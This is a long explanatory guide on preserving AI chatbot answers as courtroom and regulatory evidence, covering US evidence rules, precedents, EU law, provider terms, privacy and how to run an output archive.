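Rule 901(a) sets a low standard, requiring only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an exhibit is what the party offering it claims. Joseph explains in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that the judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find the exhibit authentic, and the jury decides whether it is. Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2023) add that the supporting evidence must itself be admissible. If the operator has left and the only account of the query program is an old email, the email may be hearsay, and the court may exclude the record as well.

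The nearest precedents concern pages from the Wayback Machine. In *United States v. Bansal* (2011), prosecutors used archived screenshots of a website against a man who sold drugs through an online pharmacy. A witness explained how the Wayback Machine works and how reliable it is, and compared the screenshots with images of the site already in evidence. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this sufficient to authenticate the screenshots.

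The Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result in *Specht v. Google Inc* (2014). Erich Specht had registered the trademark "Android Data" and sued Google over the name of its phone software. Google replied that Specht had abandoned the mark in 2002. Specht offered archived copies of former clients' web pages from 2005 that showed the mark. The trial judge excluded them because no affidavit described the archive's reliability. The appeals court agreed, and Google won.

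In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), prosecutors offered archived copies of websites that the defendant had registered for an advertising fraud. The Internet Archive's office manager explained how the Archive captures and preserves pages, and confirmed that the screenshots matched its stored copies. The court found this testimony sufficient and distinguished *Novak v. Tucows* (2009), in which a party had offered archived pages with no testimony about where they came from.

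The Fifth Circuit's *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring, Incorporated* (2022) was about the terms of an online auction. Davie Shoring bid $177,500 for a housing module and then refused to pay, saying the terms limited its liability to 20% of the bid, or $35,500. The other $142,000 therefore depended on the wording of a web page. Davie Shoring offered a printout of the terms through an office manager at the auction house, who had found them on another firm's website with a colleague's help. It also asked the judge to take judicial notice of the Wayback Machine's copy, that is, to accept it without proof as something nobody could reasonably question.

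The trial judge accepted both, and the Fifth Circuit reversed. The office manager could say only that the printout was what she had found on the internet. The court also held that a private internet archive isn't a source whose accuracy is beyond reasonable question.

The first office manager's testimony was enough because the manager worked for the archive and could explain how it made its copies. The second manager's testimony was not enough because that manager knew neither the auction website's record-keeping nor the archive's. The courts wanted a witness who could explain the process, but the witness didn't have to be an engineer. Law Journal Newsletters' *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2018) notes that some courts take judicial notice of archived pages. The Internet Archive often doesn't get this treatment, so a small output archive shouldn't count on it.

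The operator in the running example can explain the query program better than most witnesses could. But a campaign group that collects chatbot errors may seem partisan, whereas the Internet Archive had no stake in those cases. Also, only the collector saw this answer, while other people may remember an archived web page. The judge would probably still admit the record because the standard is so low, but the company would then tell the jury that the collector made it up. A notarised connection or a second collector's results would help most at that point.

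General doubts about digital evidence may not help the company much. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, cites a 2019 appeal in *United States v. Peterson*. The trial judge had properly refused to let the defence show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence couldn't connect this to the messages in the case. By the same reasoning, the company couldn't simply show jurors how to edit a web page in a browser.

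The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) on fabricated evidence, which it is holding in reserve. A party who claims that an exhibit is an AI fake would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text, so it could apply to a chatbot answer that the collector faked with another model, but as worded it wouldn't cover one that the collector typed by hand.

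### A certificate in place of a witness

Calling a witness to authenticate an archived page can be expensive. At Chelsea Manning's court-martial in 2013, the prosecution offered a Wayback Machine capture of a WikiLeaks page. The judge ruled that the capture wasn't a business record and that the archive's custodian would have to travel from San Francisco to Maryland to authenticate it. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) uses this case to explain why federal rulemakers added Rules 902(13) and 902(14), which took effect in December 2017. Together with an older rule, they let a written certificate replace the witness if the other side doesn't genuinely dispute the process.

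| Rule | What the certificate shows | Use in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 902(11) | An organisation made the record at the time, as part of its regular activity | The log of who handled the records |
| 902(13) | An electronic process that produces an accurate result generated the record | The raw captures |
| 902(14) | A digital copy matches the original, usually by hash | The copy given to the court |

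The operator certifies the query program, which produces an "accurate result" if it saves what the server sent, even when the answer itself is wrong. The phrase may still cause an argument, since system B's answer about Georgia was wrong. The operator can support the certification with a test. Suppose a university sets up a server that returns known text, and the program sends it 500 queries. If all 500 saved copies match, the program's error rate is very probably below 0.6%.

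Joseph advises that the certificate should contain what the witness would have said in court about their qualifications, the process they followed and the facts they know. A bare statement that the record is authentic is not enough. The voter must also give the company reasonable written notice and let it inspect both the record and the certificate. Joseph suggests combining Rules 902(11) and 902(13) for a Wayback Machine page, and the same combination can be used for a record from an output archive.

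A certificate establishes only authenticity, so the company can still raise every other objection. It also can't contain opinions. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* warns against using one as a "Trojan Horse" for a witness's interpretation of a result. The certificate for the Georgia record can therefore quote the answer exactly, but it shouldn't state that the answer was wrong or that system B had changed.

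### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the courtroom, offered in court to prove that what it says is true. Courts distrust it because the other side can't cross-examine that person. The Georgia answer falls outside this definition for two reasons. A chatbot is not a person, and the voter isn't offering the answer as true. Her case is that the answer was false, and she needs only to show that the chatbot gave it.

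The first reason may not last. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. He argues that no present rule squarely prevents, for example, a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. Bellin would close that gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The voter's record should survive that change because the second reason would still apply.

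If the voter instead offered system B's answer that its developer had updated it in June, she would be relying on that answer being true. Under Bellin's proposal, the answer would be hearsay unless an exception applied. It would also be weak evidence under any rule, because chatbots often have little information about their own updates.

The summary contains more hearsay than the record does. A volunteer's mark of "wrong" is a person's statement, and the summary depends on its truth. The archivist's entries in the custody log raise the same problem. The log may qualify for the business records exception, though the company could object that an archive built for disputes isn't keeping ordinary records. The simplest solution for the scores is to have the scorer testify, or to have an expert check the 40 answers and testify about them.

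### Expert reliability

Rule 1006 allows a party to summarise records that are too numerous to examine conveniently in court, as long as the other side gets access to the originals. A party could use this rule to present an uncontroversial count, such as the number of answers that contain a particular web address. But a claim that system B's behaviour changed between May and June is an inference, and a statistician would normally have to present it as expert testimony under Rule 702. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, that it rests on sufficient data, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably.

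Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.001 for 14 wrong answers out of 20 against 3 out of 20. That would be good evidence of a change if the collector had published a plan to compare these two weeks on this question, but poor evidence if the expert picked the question after looking through 2,000 pairs of question and system, because the corrected threshold would then be 0.000025. An expert who left out the other 1,999 comparisons would give the company a strong objection under Rule 702.

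The company's expert might argue that answers from the same day aren't independent, or that the two weeks were scored under different rules. The voter's expert should be ready to respond, for example with a test that shuffles whole days and a rescoring of all 40 answers with the dates hidden.

If an AI model did the scoring, someone has to defend the model too. The expert should be able to name its version and give its error rate on answers that people have also scored. For the 40 Georgia answers, it is easier to have two people do the scoring.

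### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers a machine's expert-like conclusion without an expert. The Advisory Committee published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to fill this gap. According to the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, that version applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" but exempted the output of basic scientific instruments.

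Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The May 2026 redraft by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules covers only AI. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, as well as notice to the other side. The committee then decided to hear from technical experts before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

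The rule's prospects have since worsened. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, says the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Even if the rule took effect, it probably wouldn't apply to the Georgia record. Both versions cover only output that would require an expert if a witness gave it in person. The operator doesn't need expertise to testify that the server returned these words, just as someone who overheard a threat doesn't need to be a psychologist to repeat it. But the redraft would cover the AI scorer's verdicts if the voter offered them as proof that thousands of answers were wrong, with no expert to explain them. The committee's note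 lists validation tests and independent evaluation among the factors a judge would consider, so the collector should test any AI scorer properly whether or not the rule takes effect.

### Chatbot answers in court so far

There are few relevant rulings. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness reported searching the case law in January and finding no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The copyright cases against AI companies involve thousands of chatbot answers, but the best-known rulings about those answers concern which prompts and logs each side must disclose.

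*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided in May 2025, comes closer. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and the parties argued over how a reasonable reader would understand the false answer. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because there were warnings that ChatGPT could be inaccurate and because ChatGPT had told the journalist in the same session that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit.

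An exhibit with only the false sentence would have left all of that out. A collector should keep the whole conversation and any warning on the page. This matters particularly for app captures, because an API response usually doesn't include the warnings the website shows.

### Time stamps in the European Union

Under Article 41 of the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts in every member state must presume that a qualified electronic time stamp shows the correct date and time, and that nobody has altered the data since. A company that disputed the date of the May records would have to produce evidence that the date is wrong.

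A time stamp is "qualified" only if it comes from a provider that a national authority has approved and put on a public list. It must also use an accurate time source, link the time to the data so that changes are detectable, and carry the provider's signature or seal. OpenTimestamps does not meet these conditions. Under Article 41, courts can't reject other time stamps merely because they are electronic or unqualified, but the collector has to prove that they are reliable. The running example already uses two time-stamping authorities each week, so it makes sense for at least one of them to be qualified.

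The presumption covers only time and integrity, so it wouldn't rebut a claim that the collector had invented the record. A 2024 amendment added a presumption of integrity and origin for documents in a qualified electronic archiving service. This probably wouldn't prove that a chatbot wrote an answer, since the service would receive the file from the collector.

### The company's own logs

The voter might do better with the company's log of her own conversation, if it still exists. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Companies must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Regulators can ask for access.

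The EU has postponed these duties. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, they now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

They may not help someone in the voter's position. The Act's list includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a general chatbot that answers a question about eligibility probably isn't one. Article 12 also doesn't generally require companies to save the full text of every answer. And if a company kept its logs for only six months, an answer from May could be gone by late November.

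A court can stop a company from deleting logs, but only from the date of the order. In the *New York Times* case, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, so many older ones were already gone. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. A voter who expects a dispute should therefore write to the company at once with the date and approximate time of the conversation and ask it to keep the log.

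Getting logs into evidence may also take some work. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors argued that Facebook chats were Facebook's business records. The Third Circuit accepted this only for facts such as which accounts exchanged messages and when, not for the content, because Facebook neither checked nor relied on what people wrote. An AI company doesn't check most of its chatbot's answers either. The voter could instead use a certificate under Rule 902(13) to show that the company's system accurately records what the chatbot wrote.

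Real users' logs can also contain few conversations about any one question. The sample of 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to produce covered about two years. If one conversation in 100,000 concerned Georgia's primary, the sample would contain about 200, or roughly two a week, which is too few to detect a change between two weeks. The archive has 20 answers a week from each system to the same question, asked in the same words.

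| Fact in dispute | Outside archive | Company's logs |
|---|---|---|
| What this voter saw | Shows only what the collector's accounts received | Can show it, if the company kept her conversation |
| How many people got wrong answers | Can't show it | Can show it, at least for a sample |
| Whether the answer to one question changed | Shows it, if the question was on the panel | Shows it only if enough users asked something similar |
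| System prompt, filter and routing behind an answer | Rarely shows them | Can show them, if the company recorded them |
| What the chatbot answered after the company deletes its logs | Still shows it | Can't show it |

### What a regulator needs

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In the summer of 2026 it began investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI had violated consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. In October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

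The FTC can thus demand internal records that no collector could get, but it can't go back to May and ask a chatbot a question. For a deception case, it has to show that a company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that it mattered to their decisions. An archive can provide records of what the company said and how the chatbot behaved on the same days.

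For example, the saved help pages and app answers show that provider B's chatbot often failed to direct voters to official websites while the help page still promised that it would. The FTC would also need evidence that voters relied on the promise or cared about it. To judge the scale of the harm, it would need the company's figures for how many people asked. The collector's accounts can't provide either.

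The archive also lets the FTC get more useful evidence from a narrower demand. A demand for every document about voting answers could produce a million pages and months of argument. With the collector's dates, the FTC can instead ask for the app's deployment records from 12 and 13 May and the log entries behind ten particular answers.

The FTC can also use the archive to check the company's reply. It could pick 50 of the collector's API request identifiers at random and look for them in the logs the company hands over. If a tenth of the entries were missing at random, the chance of finding all 50 would be about 0.5%. The company shouldn't know in advance which identifiers the FTC has.

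A collector who submits records to a regulator should include a short summary, an index, the published plan, a list of gaps and the name of someone who can answer questions. An investigator can act on a tip that would be inadmissible in court, and the FTC can admit reliable hearsay in its own administrative hearings. But the FTC also sues in federal court, where the ordinary rules of evidence apply, so the collector should prepare the records to meet those rules from the start.

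### A certification for one week's records

The invented certification below is for week 20. It opens by stating who the witness is and how they know the facts, following the pattern of two documents: the *Standard Affidavit* (2022) of Page Vault, a company that captures web pages for lawyers, and a sworn declaration by Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive. A lawyer should adapt the text to the case and the court.

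> **Certification under Federal Rules of Evidence 902(11), 902(13) and 902(14)**
>
> I, (name), declare:
>
> 1. I am over 18 and not a party to this case. I wrote the archive's query program and have operated it since (date). I have (qualifications). I have personal knowledge of the facts below and could testify to them.
>
> 2. Every week the program sends 400 fixed questions to five AI systems through their providers' APIs, 20 times each. It saves each request and response before any other software processes them. It replaces the archive's secret key with a marked placeholder and changes nothing else. Version 2.3.1 ran throughout week 20, from 11 to 17 May 2026. Its code is Attachment A.
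>
> 3. The program accurately saves what it sends and receives. On 10 May 2026 I used it to send 500 test queries to a university's server, which returned known text. All 500 saved responses matched that text exactly.
>
> 4. The archive makes these records every week as a regular practice. The program makes each one at the time of the query. The archive's staff log each transfer of the records when it happens. The log for week 20 is Attachment B.
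>
> 5. The published plan for week 20 had 40,000 queries. The archive holds an outcome for 39,963: 39,612 answers, 228 refusals and 123 errors. It has no outcome for 37. Attachment C lists them. Four were askings of question 137 to system B, and I do not know why those four are missing.
>
> 6. The program computed a SHA-256 hash of each record when it saved it. It lodged a hash covering the records with OpenTimestamps every night, and one covering the whole week with two time-stamping authorities on 17 May 2026. The proofs are Attachment D.
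>
> 7. Exhibit 1 is a copy of the record of asking 5 of question 137 to system B, sent on 12 May 2026 at 14:03:07 UTC. Exhibit 2 is a drive with copies of all the records from week 20. On (date) the archivist gave me access to the originals. I computed the hashes of the originals and the copies, and they were identical.
>
> 8. I do not certify that any answer is true or false, which model produced it, or that any member of the public received it.
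>
> I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct. Executed on (date).
>
> (signature)

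## Collecting lawfully, publishing safely and keeping the archive running

The certification for week 20 names the operator and attaches the query program's code, so the provider will learn how the collector got the answers. If the collector broke the provider's terms of service, an American court would probably still admit the records in a civil case, but the provider could close the collector's account or sue for breach of contract.

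### What the providers' terms allow

Providers restrict automated use of their apps much more than of their APIs. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals, and its *Europe Terms of Use* forbid users to extract output "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid access through bots and scripts unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit automated access that ignores a website's machine-readable instructions, such as a robots.txt file, which lists what visiting programs may do. These terms also apply to people who haven't signed in.

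APIs are meant to be used by programs, so collecting the 40,000 weekly API records is much less likely to breach the providers' terms. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* barred customers from extracting data "other than as permitted through the APIs". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current agreement for API customers to 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers both its apps and its API. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* says the current version took effect on 12 November 2026.

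| Activity | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated questions to the app | Forbidden | Forbidden without permission | Forbidden where robots.txt or similar instructions disallow it |
| Training a model on the answers | Forbidden if the model competes with OpenAI | Forbidden without authorisation | Forbidden |
| Getting around safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden without authorisation | Adversarial prompts allowed only in Google's own testing programs |

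The 500 weekly app answers therefore need a person to type the questions. It is unclear whether a browser tool may record the traffic while that person types, so the collector should ask for written permission. Volunteers who use their own accounts for the project must type the questions themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid sharing an account. Anthropic also forbids unauthorised proxies, so a collector who sends queries through a relay should check that Anthropic allows this.

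Some terms restrict what the collector can publish. The April 2026 version of Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2026), since replaced, barred customers from showing a preview product's output to third parties without written permission. It exempted a list of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers used them through Google's cloud API. Collectors who add a new model in its first week should check for such a rule before paying for answers they can't publish.

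Anthropic's consumer terms also forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this clause could cover publishing a model's wrong answer about voting. It might not be enforceable in the United States, where the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments.

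### If the provider objects

A provider is more likely to close a collector's account than to sue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users appeal. The collector should save the notice, appeal, and list the missing queries as gaps. Opening a new account to get around a ban would break Anthropic's rules and give a company's lawyer an easy way to attack the collector's honesty. Closure can also destroy evidence. Under its older business terms, OpenAI deleted a customer's content within 30 days of the agreement ending, unless the law required OpenAI to keep it. This is another reason to fetch the provider's stored copies soon after each round.

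Computer-misuse law is a smaller risk for a collector who uses an ordinary account. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the Act merely by using access they already have for a forbidden purpose. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge found that researchers would not commit this crime by testing job websites with fake accounts, even though the sites' terms prohibited it.

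The risk rises sharply once a company tells the collector to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found a violation after the defendant ignored a cease-and-desist letter. A collector who gets such a letter should pause queries to that provider and call a lawyer. Other countries have their own statutes, so a project with servers or staff abroad also needs local legal advice.

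### Why providers set limits, and the case for a safe harbour

Providers have real reasons for these limits. Automated accounts can overload a service or search for ways around its safeguards, and a competitor can train a cheaper model on the answers. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) gives user privacy as another reason, since chat logs can be very personal.

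These worries apply much less to an output archive. In the running example, the collector sends each system 8,000 questions a week, less than one a minute. A competitor could train on the published answers, but it could buy the same amount of text each week for $1,000 or less. Answers to the collector's own questions reveal nothing about other users. Metaxa and Engler argue that companies would benefit from better evidence about their products, though they recognise that companies have an incentive to avoid public criticism.

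Researchers have proposed a safe harbour in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts, and researchers would promise to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that the researchers behind the proposal examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. About 350 researchers signed an open letter asking for basic protections, according to a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*.

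In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a security company, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. The safe harbour protects a collector only if the provider has adopted it. It focuses on finding and fixing risks, so a collector should check whether it covers asking the same routine question about Georgia every week for years.

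The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to some company data, but lawmakers designed it mainly for online platforms and search engines. The right applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to apply through a national regulator for non-public data they need to study risks to society.

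The right to a chatbot's data depends on where the chatbot runs. The AI summaries in Google Search and Grok's replies on X are part of designated services. A stand-alone chatbot falls under the data-access rules only if the Commission designates it, so an applicant should check the current list. The DSA also gives researchers access to public data on designated services, which can include Grok's public replies but not private chats. Neither route entitles a collector to send automated questions.

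### What the archive can publish

**Copyright.** OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the user, and Google doesn't claim ownership. In the United States, text that an AI wrote alone has no copyright. For this rule, Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?* (2024) cites the appeals court ruling in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the Supreme Court declined to review in 2026. The collector can therefore usually publish the answers but can't stop others from copying them.

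An answer may still contain somebody else's text, such as song lyrics or a news article. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI promises to cover API customers against claims that distributing an answer infringes someone's rights, but not if the customer knew or should have known of the problem. A collector testing whether a chatbot reproduces lyrics could hardly claim ignorance. It is safer to publish short extracts and state how long the matching passage is.

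**Defamation.** Suppose system C wrongly answers that a named candidate for county clerk has a fraud conviction. In many legal systems, anyone who repeats a defamatory claim can be liable for it, even if they name the source. A report that quotes the claim, states clearly that it is false and explains why it matters carries much less risk than a searchable file of raw answers, where a stranger might find only the accusation. The public file should replace the name with a placeholder. ChatGPT's terms also require organisations to cover OpenAI's losses if a third party sues over their use of the service or its output.

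**Dangerous content.** If the panel includes requests for help with weapons, the collector can publish how often each system refused without publishing the instructions the systems gave or the prompt wording that elicited them. The provider should get the details before publication so it can fix the problem. Anthropic's policy also requires the collector to get authorisation before instructing the model to produce harmful output. Possessing some material, such as sexual images of children, is a crime in most countries, so an archive shouldn't try to collect it.

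**Personal data.** The collector writes the panel's questions, so they needn't contain private details. Shared chats are much riskier, as 404 Media's reporting on conversations on the Internet Archive's site shows. AI Incident Database's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025) reproduces the researcher's own account, which gives a total of 143,142 links. The Claude chats listed their creators' full names.

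The researcher also found access keys for Amazon's cloud and other services that looked valid. An automatic tool for finding such secrets worked poorly on the chats, so the researcher had to search for patterns and review the results by hand. People therefore need to read each shared chat before an archive publishes it. Reading 143,142 conversations at one minute each would take about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work, so a small archive should publish only a sample.

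Donated chats are better because the user has agreed to share them. Nicholas thinks they raise few privacy concerns but warns that donors may not be typical users. A donor's chat can also describe a colleague's illness or a friend's divorce, and those people haven't agreed to share that information. The consent form should explain whether the chat may appear in public or in court, and how the donor can withdraw it.

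### Publishing a hash now and the text later

The collector can anchor a sensitive record immediately and keep its text private for months or years. The collector should commit to a release date for a whole group of records, such as 1 December for every answer about voting from week 20, so that readers don't suspect that only convenient answers will be released.

Some texts should never become public, but vetted readers can examine them under a confidentiality agreement. These readers should include an expert chosen by the provider, since a record that only the collector's friends can see won't convince many people. A university can also check that the public copies differ from the originals only in the marked placeholders.

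A plain hash can give away a short text. If the hidden answer is either "Yes" or "No", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The collector can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it, and keeping the salt private along with the text. The collector has to add salts from the first day, because adding one later produces a new hash that the old anchors don't cover.

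Salts also make it possible to delete a record without breaking the proofs. Suppose the archivist has to delete record C from the toy tree whose root is 22. They destroy its text and its salt but keep its hash, 88. The inclusion proof for record D uses C's hash, not its text, so it still leads to 22. But if a hash chain is built from the full records, nobody can recompute the link for a missing one. Chaining the records' hashes instead avoids this problem.

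The library and the university have to delete their copies too. Otherwise, the next routine check might flag the deleted record as damaged and restore it from another copy. The custody log should give the record's number, the date and the general reason, without repeating the private details. Before the deletion, someone outside the project should confirm the record's score, so the collector can't use a privacy request to get rid of an awkward answer.

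EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure, but it makes exceptions for legal claims and for some research and public-interest archives, so the collector doesn't have to grant every erasure request. Moving the text from the public file to the restricted store may be enough. If a lawsuit is under way or likely, the collector should talk to a lawyer before deleting anything. The right to erasure belongs to individuals, so a provider can't use it to remove an answer it dislikes.

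### Keeping some questions secret

Once the question panel is public, a provider can raise its score without improving its chatbot's answers to other questions. For instance, one line in the system prompt could fix the Georgia answer. That would help voters in Georgia, but the panel score would then overstate the chatbot's reliability on unpublished questions. Training a model on web pages that reprint the panel with the correct answers can also inflate the score by accident.

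To guard against this, the collector could publish 300 of the 400 questions, keep 100 secret, and publish a salted hash of each secret question before the first round. The collector should choose the secret questions at random so that the two sets are about equally hard. Each January, the collector would publish 25 randomly chosen secret questions with their salts and add 25 new secret ones.

Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of the secret questions wrong before the release. Three months later, it gets 6% of the 25 released questions wrong and 19% of the 75 that are still secret. Publication probably explains the improvement on the released questions. The collector should compare the results question by question, because the 500 weekly answers in the released group come from only 25 questions and so aren't independent.

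The provider still receives every secret question when the collector asks it. In the apps, the collector should at least turn off the setting that lets the company train on conversations. Staff shouldn't use the rating buttons either, because Anthropic may train on a rated conversation even if the user has opted out. A provider could still look up the archive's account, so the checks from unconnected accounts are still necessary.

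Outsiders can't judge whether a hidden question is fair until its release, but vetted readers can inspect it before then. Any claim that readers need to check immediately should be based on the public questions.

### Why archives stop

Even a cheap archive can be short-lived. DailyBench, a project that tested AI models every day, cost about $5 a day and ended after 40 days, having spent about $200 in total. Staff usually cost more than answers. If the running example spends $14,800 a year on answers, one full-time salary of $90,000 would be about six times as much. The collector should decide in advance what to drop if money runs short. Keeping only 40 core questions would cut the yearly bill for answers to about $1,480 and keep those questions' records going.

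Endpoints also change their rules, as GPT-4.1's did when hourly requests for a single token stopped working. Google has renamed its Vertex AI API the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* tracked 71 endpoints at the provider Chutes for an average of 67 days each, although the study lasted more than four months. Some probably joined late, and others may have disappeared. An archive that follows particular models will keep losing them, so it should also follow each company's default chatbot, whichever model runs it.

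The terms can change too. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes to its consumer terms that seriously disadvantage users, but other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. The daily copies of companies' statements should therefore include their terms.

An archive can lose access to sites without doing anything wrong, as happened to the Wayback Machine. In April 2026, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) cited Wired's count of 241 sites blocking the archive's crawler, including 23 news organisations. Publishers feared that AI companies would train models on the archived articles. Some of these publishers still use the archive in their own reporting, and more than 100 media workers signed a letter supporting it. The Wayback Machine's director, Graham, pointed to its controls against large-scale copying and was in talks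 to regain access.

*AI scraping is unintentionally hurting the Wayback Machine* (2026) explains that many tools that block AI companies' crawlers can also block web archives. An AI provider that tightens its defences against copying could unintentionally shut out an output archive too. It gives some protection if several institutions collect through their own accounts, but a rule that applies to every customer would affect them all.

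Staff departures are easier to prepare for. Every few months, a second person should run a full round using only the written instructions, to find what they leave out. The institution should own the accounts and pay the bills, so that the archive doesn't depend on an employee's credit card. Before they leave, operators should sign certifications for the weeks they worked on, because a court may need their evidence years later.

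### Who should run it

| Host | Independence | Money | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Good, unless the project depends on AI companies for funding or free credits | Grants that often last only a few years | Weak if one researcher runs everything |
| Library | Good | Steady but tight budgets | Usually the best |
| News organisation | Mixed, since some publishers sue AI companies and others sell them content | Depends on the newsroom's budget | Weak once editors move on to other stories |
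| Regulator | Independent of the companies but not of the government | Public funds | Good until political priorities change |
| Consortium | Good, if no single member controls the archive | Members share the cost | Good, but decisions are slow |

A small consortium is probably the best choice, with a university running the queries and a library keeping the originals. The university has people who can repair the program and analyse the results, while the library is more likely to exist in thirty years. A second university could run part of the panel as a check. Journalists and regulators can use the records without controlling the questions, which matters because either may end up in a dispute with a provider.

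The members should agree at the start on who takes over if the first university leaves. The successor will need the program, the instructions and enough money for at least six months. It will also need its own accounts, because sharing them is against the rules. A new account or location may change the answers, so both universities should run the panel for several weeks before the first one stops.
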